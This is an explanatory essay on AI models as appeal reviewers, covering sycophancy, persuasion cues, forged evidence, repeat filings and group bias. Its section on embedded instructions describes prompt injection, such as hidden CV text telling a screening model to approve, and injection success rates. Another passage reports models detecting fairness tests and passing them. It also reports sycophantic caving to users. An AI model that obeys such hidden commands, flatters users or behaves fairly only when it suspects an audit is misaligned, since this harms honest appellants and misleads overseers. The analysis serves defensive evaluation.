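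Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found that emotion affected models' judgements. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on the narrator of each post, then received the same post as a message from a user. Between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgements disappeared when the model was talking to the person it had criticised. That share rose by about 13 percentage points on average when the model was told that the user had been feeling lonely, and by about 10 when it was told that the user was distressed.

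The first of these results partly reflects the design. The models were told to comment on the narrator's behaviour, but were given no instruction when the post came from the user, so some may have left out criticism because nobody had asked for it. This doesn't affect the comparison between emotional and neutral users, since the instructions were the same for both. But joy also removed about 8 points, so sympathy for someone who is suffering seems to explain only part of the effect.

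The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model endorsed a specific answer, and all their users were already pressuring the model. Li and colleagues counted how often free-form replies left out criticism. When they ran a similar test on unpopular opinions, sad, angry or distressed users mostly received replies that took no position. GPT-4o, for example, moved from disagreement to no position 63 percentage points more often when the user was angry. Yang and colleagues would have counted such a reply as resisting the pressure.

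A reviewer model that is allowed to ask for more evidence can do so instead of upholding or reversing a decision. If Dana's paragraph about losing her only income made the model ask for another document when it would otherwise have rejected her appeal, her account would stay frozen for longer and the marketplace's figures would show no wrongful reversal. A company could check for this by adding such paragraphs to old appeals or removing them, then counting the model's requests for evidence as well as its rulings.

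It could also keep the ruling separate from the letter. The model would first decide the appeal in a note to staff that calls Dana "the appellant", and a second step would write her a kind reply without reopening the decision. This may help less with factual questions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both cases.

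### The trouble with a stubborn reviewer

Choosing the model that gives in least could mean choosing one that also resists correction when it is wrong, as Shapira and colleagues show. They added a suggested answer to factual questions, presenting it either as the user's own view or as that of an expert, a textbook or a similar source. Half the suggestions were right, and in those cases the model's own answer was wrong.

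Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also adopted the credible source's suggestion less often (27% compared with 98%), and it resisted the suggestion even when the source was right. An appeals desk that used Opus 5 would make fewer wrongful reversals, but it would also reject appeals from some honest sellers who sent good evidence.

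Instructions that warned models against sycophancy had the same side effect. They made the models less willing to follow the user and also less willing to follow the better source, and the two reductions were closely correlated. In two small open models, the researchers then disabled 1,000 of the internal weights that supported giving in to users. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Even so, when a user and a credible source disagreed, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source, so they do distinguish between assertion and evidence to some extent. (Whether the evidence is real is another matter.)

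A fair hearing requires both resistance to baseless arguments and openness to valid ones, so a test of persuadability needs to measure both. It should track how often the model gives in to a confident appeal with no merit, and how often it reverses a decision when the appellant supplies a fact that should change the result. A company that measured only the first would choose the model least responsive to appeals, including valid ones.

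Asking for step-by-step reasoning is a more promising but incomplete remedy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six older models and found that reasoning usually made them less likely to adopt a suggested answer, although it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to do so on factual questions. When a model did adopt the suggestion, its reasoning sometimes contained one-sided arguments or calculation errors that supported it. The length, vocabulary and tone of the text barely changed, so a busy staff member might not notice these flaws.

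### Substance or style?

Judges' persuadability is partly a virtue if they favour GPT-5.1 over GPT-4o because it finds better legal points, but a fault if they favour it because it writes more smoothly. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways to find out which reason applies.

The researchers first gave all the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the gap between advocates came from the substance of their arguments, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up. The gap shrank slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

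In a more direct test, an advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. With the summary, GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of the time and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Good points therefore help, and they help GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more, presumably because GPT-5.1 already makes most of them without the summary.

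Suttle and Lillis also found that persuadability was usually highest in the American cases and lowest in the Irish ones. Models have probably been trained on more American law, so this could mean that legal substance affects their decisions when their training covers the relevant law well. But the study included only five cases per country, and the American five may just have been easier to argue well.

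Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1's arguments first, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o's last, though the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little better than chance, so their choices are an unreliable standard. Still, the model judges seem to penalize something in GPT-4o's writing that doesn't bother people much.

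The number of arguments mattered for some judges. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Dana can't know which model will judge her appeal, so whether a fourth argument helps or hurts her is partly luck. Arguments that relied mainly on the text of a rule also did better than those that relied on its purpose, but this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them.

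Substance has some influence, but these tests don't show how much of the gap it explains. A marketplace could reduce the part due to style by having one model turn each appeal into a list of facts, evidence and objections before another model rules on it. Marek's angry lines and Dana's careful ones would then look more alike. Marek's list would still lack the point about refurbished goods, unless the first model also had to look for arguments the appellant had missed.

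### Hearing the other side

Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side results are the best evidence that an opposing case protects a ruling, since models abandoned fewer correct answers when the original reasoning appeared beside the challenge. Suttle and Lillis argue that a second advocate largely neutralises sycophancy, because the model no longer has a single user to agree with. That is plausible, but they didn't test a two-sided argument in a conversation that contained the judge's own earlier ruling.

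Having an advocate on each side protects against one-sided persuasion only if the model can compare the arguments. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its ruling in 82% of trials when it started afresh and saw only the opposing argument. With an advocate on each side, it looked like the least persuadable judge in the study, but swapping the order of the sides changed most of its rulings. The second advocate stopped the first from winning nearly every time, but the model was then guessing instead of weighing the arguments.

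An opposing advocate could also make Dana's position worse. The marketplace has no one to argue for the suspension, so it would probably ask a model to write that case. Her few paragraphs would then compete with a polished brief. In the study, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in at least 63% of trials with every judge. If the marketplace wants both sides heard, it should have the same model write the best case for each side from the same file, and let Dana correct hers before the reviewer rules.

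## Can appellants trick the model?

Appellants can sometimes trick the model, although the crudest tricks now mostly fail. Leading models from 2026 seldom obey a command hidden in the text they judge, and appellants gain little by flattering the model or falsely claiming that most people agree with them. A plausible false fact is harder to stop, because nothing in the text shows that it is false. Filing repeatedly can also work, since a dishonest appellant needs to win only once.

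A hypothetical third seller, Viktor, has a file that looks just like Dana's, but his headphones really are counterfeit. He needs the model to wrongly reverse the decision against him.

### Flattery, false majorities and other cues

Viktor could add sentences that sound persuasive but contain no evidence. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works, using maths problems. GPT-4o wrote up to 540 solutions with deliberate mistakes, and 14 models marked each one from 0 to 5. The researchers then inserted persuasive language into the solutions and had the models mark them again.

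Researchers tested seven techniques for persuading a model to give a solution a higher mark. The added text might flatter the model, plead hardship or stress the effort behind the solution. It might claim that an expert had checked the work or that 93% of people agreed with it. It might also tell the model that agreeing was part of its nature, or that it had given similar work high marks before. This last technique, called consistency, raised marks the most, by 3.55% on average.

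But that average includes only the cases in which the mark went up. A fuller count is possible for four of the models, whose published scores cover 42 combinations of technique and problem set.

| Marker | Combinations in which the average mark rose | Average change over all 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | +2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40 | +1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30 | +1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | −0.7% |

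The rise was only about a tenth of a point even for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o more often marked the solutions down, especially when they claimed majority support. The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that would not be a sensible choice for hearing appeals. The average mark it gave on one set of 40 problems rose from 3.07 to 4.69 after a claim of expert approval.

Combining techniques had a larger effect. For Qwen 2.5 14B, consistency alone raised marks by about 2.4% and the appeal to the model's nature alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This pair was one of the most effective of the 21 possible, so its effect isn't typical.

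A warning in the prompt to ignore persuasion weakened the appeals to consistency and pity but did little against the appeals to effort or to the model's nature. Asking the model to explain its mark tended to make things worse, because the persuasive language ended up in the explanation. However, Hwang and colleagues tried these remedies on only one model and one problem set, where no single technique had raised marks by as much as 2%, so there was little effect to remove.

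A tenth of a point would change the outcome of an appeal only in a close case. Using two techniques at once could have a larger effect, and an appellant like Viktor is free to use all seven.

The closest study to a replication on 2026 models is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, in which models chose between two answers. It counted a cue as a bias only if the cue wrongly changed clearly more than 5 in 100 verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. By that standard, claiming majority support for an answer biased none of the five chat models from 2026 but did bias five of the eight decision models. Padding an answer now hurts its chances, whereas it helped with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

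Invented citations have a large effect, but they mostly hurt the answer that contains them. When the researchers added one to the worse of two answers, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they added one to the better answer, the model's accuracy fell to 41%. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, fake citations changed around 30% of verdicts for every chat model, including Claude Opus 5.5. The models may be right to distrust such citations. A test with real citations would show whether they also penalise appellants who cite a genuine regulation.

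Confident wording may not help Viktor either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that definite language was associated with persuading people but had no detectable effect on the judgements of eight models.

One possible defence is to look for signs of bias inside the model. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of open models as they marked answers containing irrelevant cues. Given one answer that the model would unfairly mark down and one that it would mark fairly, the detector could tell them apart about 82% of the time on new kinds of question, compared with about 63% for a detector that used only the text. But the first detector learned to predict only marks that were too low, so it might protect Dana from an unfair penalty but miss Viktor's flattery. It also needs access to the model's internals,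 which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

### False facts and forged documents

An appellant trying to trick the model would probably do better to lie plainly than to use persuasive rhetoric. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examined 41 techniques for writing misleading explanations for models that judge answers about images. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, and the ratings had almost no relation to how badly the explanations misled the judges. A filter for flattery or urgency would therefore miss many misleading explanations.

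In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents negotiated over slots in their calendars. False assertions were associated with better outcomes, and most persuasion techniques with worse ones. This also fits the idea that a false fact is more useful than a persuasive tone, although the agents chose their own techniques and may have turned to rhetoric when they were already losing.

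Models are good at detecting bad reasoning. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* put flawed reasoning into the better of two answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict 97% of the time and Opus 5.5 93% of the time. But Viktor can reason soundly from a false claim. He should get his shop back if he bought 400 genuine pairs from a wholesaler, but he didn't buy them.

Closer reading can't separate files that look the same, as in the earlier example of 100 sellers. Bayes' rule makes this more precise:

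$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{appeal})}{P(\text{lying}\mid\text{appeal})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{lying})}\times\frac{P(\text{appeal}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{appeal}\mid\text{lying})}$$

The last fraction measures how informative the appeal is. A careless forgery, with quantities that don't match the listings, is much more likely to come from a liar than from an honest seller, so the fraction is small and reading the appeal helps. But if Viktor can produce exactly the letter and invoice that an honest seller would send, the fraction is 1 and the appeal provides no evidence either way.

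A call to the wholesaler can help show whether a seller is honest. Suppose 70% of the sellers are honest, as in that example, and a call confirms 95% of real purchases but only 2% of fake ones, because a few liars have an accomplice. With these invented figures, a confirmation raises the probability that the seller is honest from 70% to 99%. The marketplace has to find the wholesaler's number itself, because the number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger. Amazon's reviewers made this kind of check when they contacted a supplier directly.

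Outside information can also make style matter less. *To Jev or Not to Jev* gave decision models a reference answer that GPT-5.6 had written separately, and had them judge whether each answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models then judged 90% to 93% of pairs correctly on one benchmark, compared with 69% to 85% without the reference. On another benchmark, Jev had been 12.9 percentage points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, but this gap almost disappeared with the reference. In an appeal, a registry entry or a supplier's reply could serve as the reference, provided it was reliable.

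Calling every wholesaler to verify invoices would be slow, but a marketplace can deter forgers by checking a random sample of appeals. If it checks one in five, someone who sends forged invoices from ten accounts has about an 11% chance of escaping every check.

### Commands hidden in an appeal

An embedded instruction is text in an appeal that gives the model a command instead of evidence or argument. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening model to approve it.

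The attack is possible because a language model receives the marketplace's instructions and Viktor's appeal as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next from all of it. Training can make the model favour the marketplace's words, and labels can mark where the appeal begins, but nothing in the model's design prevents text in the appeal from working as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C thinks language models may never have an equally complete fix.

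The best models now resist simple attempts to trick them very well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* told every model to ignore claims about grading, then took the worse of two answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|
| DReX-Max, a decision model | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
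| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Jev 1.14, a decision model | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide, a decision model | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model | 77.3% |

Some models seem to have treated the note as a sign of a bad answer, since Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%. The gap between models matters more to a company choosing one. Mercury-Decide followed half the notes but was about as accurate as the stronger decision models on ordinary comparisons, so a company that tested only accuracy could easily pick it. The notes were also fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model.

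Defences have improved quickly in tests on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.6% against Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as the best performer yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be around 2%, and a large platform might receive thousands of attempts.

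A company therefore needs a system that is safe even when the model follows the wrong person's instructions. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the model can do, and quotes the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person has. An appeals desk can apply this by denying the model access to other sellers' accounts and to payment tools. It can't apply the principle completely, because the model still rules on the appeal, and Viktor wants to control that ruling. Code outside the model could block any seller's reinstatement until a registry search or a call to the supplier was on record. Viktor's hidden text might still win him a favourable recommendation, but it couldn't put that check on record.

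Filters that search for known attack phrases are weaker, since attackers can keep rewording a command. When the system does find an embedded instruction, it should probably pass the appeal to a person instead of rejecting it, because Dana might have attached a third party's document without noticing the instruction in it.

### Filing until it works

Suppose an appeal with no merit has a 5% chance of success. If Viktor files it ten times and the results are independent, his chance of winning at least once is

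$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

With 20 filings it would be 64%. So a reviewer that looks strict on each appeal could be quite lenient towards people who keep filing.

Real filings aren't independent, because the same model weaknesses and case facts affect all of them. An average success rate of 5% could arise in several ways.

| How meritless appeals succeed | Win at least once in ten filings |
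|---|---|
| Every appeal has a 5% chance each time | 40% |
| One in ten has a 50% chance each time, and the rest have none | 10% |
| One in twenty always succeeds, and the rest never do | 5% |

The evidence suggests that real models fall between the extremes. Across most of the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Sending a second filing to another model wouldn't make the results independent either, since models tend to fail on the same cases.

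Attacks on AI agents show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts when the model had no extra safeguards. When attackers had 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached that rate within eight attempts.

Viktor can do better by changing his appeal after each refusal. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model's feedback to rewrite the instructions of models that answered Swiss law exam questions. After six rounds, the judge's scores on new questions had risen by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. In one case, instructions tuned on one judge raised another judge's scores by 12 points. The study reports only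 the judges' scores, so the answers may have become legally sounder or only better at getting high scores from these judges.

This kind of learning takes a lot of data. The researchers scored 960 answers to evaluate each candidate set of instructions, far more feedback than one suspended seller will get. A firm that files thousands of appeals for its clients could collect enough and apply what it learned from one client's appeals to another's.

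The obvious defence is to limit repeat filings, but limits also hurt honest people. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 appeals deserve to succeed, and the model grants 85% of those and 5% of the other 700. If everyone who loses files again, with independent results, the model would grant about 38 more deserving appeals and 33 more undeserving ones. A limit of one filing per person would block both groups.

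| Filings allowed | Deserving appellants who never win | Meritless appeals that win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 |
| 2 | 7 | 68 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 |

Allowing a second filing lets 38 more honest sellers win their appeals, but so do 33 sellers who should have lost, which may be a fair trade. Allowing a third helps only about 6 more honest sellers, while another 32 win who should have lost. In practice, a second filing would help honest sellers less than this, because a model that misread the counterfeit rule once would probably misread it again.

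A simple cap is also hardest on people who didn't know what evidence to send. If Dana learns from her refusal that she should have attached proof of the wholesaler's registration, she needs another chance to send it. A better rule might allow a repeat appeal only if it includes new evidence, and require a person to review it. Viktor could send a new forgery, so the reviewer would have to check the evidence with its source.

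### Appeals written by AI

Many appellants no longer have to write their own appeals. *RadOnc-GPT* (2023) proposed that language models draft insurance appeals for cancer doctors and help insurers with their paperwork. By 2026, popular consumer columns were giving similar advice. One, *Your insurer’s AI denied your claim in 1.2 seconds* (Komando, 2026), suggests that readers use their own AI to respond to an insurer's AI.

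Language models can write good letters to insurers, at least by doctors' standards. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 physician-validated scenarios. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval before treatment, so these letters were first requests, not appeals. The models averaged more than 97% on the marking scheme, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 11.98 out of 12, mainly because it better anticipated insurers' reasons for refusal. The letters were weaker on the administrative details that insurers require.

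A high mark for a letter doesn't show that an insurer would approve the request. The study leaves that question for future work. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, likewise judged letters for 29 kidney-care scenarios by their correctness and clinical reasoning. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) argues that drafting help would be useful because appealing is laborious, but adds that some reviewers barely consider the letters, so generic or inaccurate ones may do no harm. Such letters could do harm if the reviewer is a model, because it processes the whole letter and may act on its mistakes.

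If nearly everyone can have AI write a competent letter, writing skill should matter less. Marek's three angry lines could become a clear explanation of the counterfeit rule, and he would no longer lose to Dana just because she writes better. This is probably the strongest argument for allowing AI-written appeals, but it depends on people having similar tools and knowing what to ask for. A business with a tuned system would still have an advantage over someone with a free chatbot.

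The same help makes appeals much easier to file. *The AI Arms Race in Claims* (Mingopoulos, 2026) says that law firms now use AI to produce insurance demands in volumes that would have been unthinkable two years earlier. The article is sponsored content on an insurance news site and concerns demands for payment rather than appeals, so it is weak evidence that appeals will surge. But a surge is plausible. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, extra questions led about 70% of banned users to give up. A chatbot could answer such questions in seconds, so they would then deter hardly anyone.

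More appeals can be a good thing, since many people with good cases don't appeal now. Suppose easier drafting adds 2,000 appeals a week to the original 1,000, and 400 of the new ones deserve to succeed. At the same success rates, the model would reinstate 340 more honest sellers and 80 more dishonest ones. The problem is that the marketplace's capacity to check facts doesn't grow as fast. If its staff can call 300 wholesalers a week, they can check 30% of 1,000 appeals but only 10% of 3,000, so Viktor's forged invoice is more likely to get through.

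The marketplace could instead use that limited capacity for cases where an outside fact would change the ruling, and let the model decide cases that depend only on the rule. It could also offer every appellant a free drafting tool that prompts them for dates, documents and the supplier's name. Marek would get the help he needs, and staff would have specific claims to check.

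## Do some groups' appeals fare worse?

Some groups' appeals probably fare worse, but the appellant's name seems to matter less than it once did. In recent tests, most models ruled almost identically on files that differed only in the name, and those that favoured one group often favoured women or Black applicants. Models react more to how a text is written than to the name. A group can also fare worse because of what happens before any model reads its appeals.

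A difference can enter at four points: who is wrongly hit by the first decision, who appeals, how they write the appeal and how the model reads it. The last two together determine how often deserving appeals succeed. If $e$ is the share of a group with a wrong first decision, $a$ the share of those people who appeal and $r$ the share of their appeals that succeed, then the share of the group left wronged is

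$$e(1-ar).$$

In an invented example, the first decision is wrong for 2% of Group A, 40% of those people appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. That leaves $0.02 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.8) = 1.36\%$ of the group with a wrong decision. For Group B the figures are 4%, 20% and 70%, which leaves 3.44%. Appeals lower both groups' error rates, but the ratio of Group B's rate to Group A's rises from 2 to about 2.5.

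| Change for Group B | Share of Group B left wronged |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.44% |
| 80% of deserving appeals succeed, as in Group A | 3.36% |
| Every deserving appeal succeeds | 3.20% |
| 40% of wronged people appeal, as in Group A | 2.88% |
| The first decision is wrong for 2%, as in Group A | 1.72% |

A company that tested only its reviewer model would find the gap between 80% and 70%, but closing that gap would help Group B very little. Real groups may differ in other ways, but the same arithmetic applies.

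### Before the model reads the appeal

Automated first decisions do treat some groups more harshly. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that score text for hate speech, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, with about five million queries between March and August 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people in one collection. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements. The collection was partly machine-written, so the rate on real posts could be different.

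The researchers also swapped identity words in otherwise unchanged sentences. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service. Words for Latin American people mostly lowered it slightly compared with words for white people, so not all the errors disadvantaged minorities. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

These tests mostly concern text about a group, which anyone can write. But the services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and dialect, which members of the group are more likely to use. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research with similar results for African American English and for the mock insults that some queer communities use in a friendly way. An appeal could correct such errors if the reviewer model interprets the context correctly, but the appeal will probably fail if the model reacts to the same words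 as the classifier did.

There is less evidence on who appeals. Chien and colleagues note that platforms seldom tell users which rule they broke or what they can do about it. This presumably deters people who find official English difficult more than it deters a business with a lawyer. In the Reddit experiment, extra questions put off most banned users. A platform that knew its users' languages could check whether second-language writers gave up more often.

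### The paired test

Researchers use a paired test to isolate the model's reading of an appeal. They copy the appeal, change only the signal of group membership, and send each version to the model in a separate session. For example, one version of Dana's appeal could carry a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Her evidence is the same in both, so a consistent difference in the rulings must come from the name.

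Only pairs with different rulings reveal anything about the gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge 24,024 pairs of job applications, and it split 1,396 of them. In 953 of those it chose only the candidate with the white-associated name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-associated name. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

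If the name had only exposed random variation, the two counts would have been about equal. A flip rate adds the two counts together, so it can't show whether they were.

The test fails when the signal also affects the merits of the appeal. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives the example of asylum in the United States, which a person can qualify for because of religious persecution. Whether an applicant's religion strengthens the claim therefore depends on the country they fled, and a model that gave applicants of every religion the same ruling would sometimes be wrong. Likewise, if a seller says she missed the deadline for a security check because she was ill, a copy of her appeal that leaves out the illness is weaker.

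A model may also recognise that its fairness is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to rank one application that appeared under four names. The models gave all four copies the same rank every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. They offered that description only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of different quality. Ties in the obvious comparison are therefore poor evidence that a model would be fair to real applicants.

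### Names

Language models' name bias in hiring has changed direction since 2023. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on real US job adverts with invented candidates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Nine favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap by race or gender.

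Vohra and Ravikiran found even less evidence of group differences in five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned group comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points. The study was large enough to rule out sizeable effects on these ratings, but was less conclusive about rankings in lending and triage. Candidate order affected rankings at least as much as any demographic signal did, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

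Vohra and Ravikiran had set out to check a 2026 study by Lukk on requests for charitable aid, which resemble appeals more than job applications do. Lukk found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They reran the original requests and got differences in the same directions, but both could have been due to chance. An appeals desk that rules on one appeal at a time would avoid the side-by-side format in which Lukk found the penalties.

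*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) covered more kinds of decision, including insurance claims and online content removal. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of rulings across 11 models. Trivial edits, such as changing punctuation, flipped about 5%, so the demographic flips were no more common than noise. However, each model judged only 100 demographic pairs, so although Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of its rulings, its true flip rate could still be around 3%.

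Changing a source's prestige had more effect, at 5.8%, and 22.6% in finance. Some of those changes may have been reasonable. In one example, an investment recommendation came from either a top bank's analyst or an amateur's blog, and a reader might sensibly trust the analyst more. The result still matters for appeals because people with less money may have fewer documents from prestigious sources to attach.

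Researchers have paid less attention to names and places outside the United States. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the gender, caste and region suggested by names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

A test for bias should cover the remedy as well as the ruling. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for the women. Similarly, an appeals model could reinstate two groups of sellers equally often but recommend longer payment holds for one group.

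### Dialect

Even with the name removed, the dialect of an appeal can reveal the writer's race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed that models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English even when nobody mentioned race. They adapted the matched guise, a linguistic method in which people judge the same speaker in two dialects. The models attached more negative traits to people who tweeted in African American English. In hypothetical decisions, they also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often convicted them of crimes or sentenced them to death. Larger models and training on human feedback did little to prevent this.

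Language models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. When the models rated each tweet alone, the standard American English versions scored about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher on articulation, but ratings of determination hardly differed. Showing the models both versions together usually widened the gaps, by 52% on average for DeepSeek V3.

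This complicates the earlier suggestion that a marketplace should put the case for upholding beside the case for reversing. The marketplace's staff will usually write in standard English, so an appellant who writes in dialect might look worse by comparison. The marketplace could test this by giving the model both cases in the same dialect.

The bias also varies between dialects of the same country. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on housing-related adjectives. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, sometimes had the opposite effect.

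The tweet ratings by Kondapally and colleagues and the housing test measured only impressions of a writer, and a model could rate a seller as inarticulate and still accept her invoice. But Hofmann and colleagues tested job and court decisions, and their results suggest that dialect can affect rulings too, although those models are now old. Dialect can also work in a user's favour. In Haq and Saldías (2026), *Dialect vs Demographics*, two small open models refused requests more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused requests that began in African American English or Singapore English. The study used invented dialect phrases and asked for sentence completions, so it is weak evidence about rulings, but it does suggest that a company should test the effects of stated and implied identity separately.

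### Second-language writing

Errors in a second language seem to matter more than a non-native style. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails by people learning Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. Some of the emails asked for a deadline extension, which is close to an appeal. Six models and 1,536 native speakers, knowing nothing about the writers, rated them on a five-point scale.

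People and models all rated the learners lower. People rated them 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on competence and similar qualities, and 0.49 lower on warmth and trustworthiness. GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95 on fluency and 0.62 on competence. Most of the other gaps were smaller than the human ones. The lower fluency ratings may be accurate, since learners are less fluent. The lower ratings for competence and trustworthiness are more worrying in an appeal, because a reviewer may have to decide whether to believe the person appealing.

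*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found almost no penalty for non-native style when the text was free of errors. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers, and six models reviewed both versions. The average scores differed by at most 0.1 points out of 10. The two studies involved different languages and tasks, but together they suggest that correcting a learner's errors could remove much of the disadvantage, even if the text still doesn't sound native.

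Confidence made more difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed confident and hedged versions of each paper, it would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. The hedged versions contained about nine times as many expressions of doubt as the originals, so ordinary hedging would probably reduce acceptance less. But second-language writers express certainty differently from native speakers, and a seller who writes "I believe the supplier may be registered" might only be trying to be polite.

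### The language of the appeal

An appeal in another language can receive a higher score than the same appeal in English. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same professionally translated answers in 23 languages. Answers tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom, about half a point apart on a five-point scale.

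With a fixed pass mark, such differences lead to different outcomes. For models trained specifically to score answers, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For two general-purpose models, the gap was 14 to 20 points (GPT-4.1 mini) and 30 to 33 points (Qwen3-32B). The models could still pick the better of two answers in the same language, so a company that tested only that ability would miss the problem.

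Zhou and colleagues found that models gave higher scores when they were less certain about the text, though this did not explain the whole effect. If the effect carries over to appeals, a desk that reverses every decision scoring above 4 would be too lenient in Hindi or too strict in English. The study didn't test yes-or-no rulings, so the effect may not carry over to them.

### Stated religion, nationality and disability

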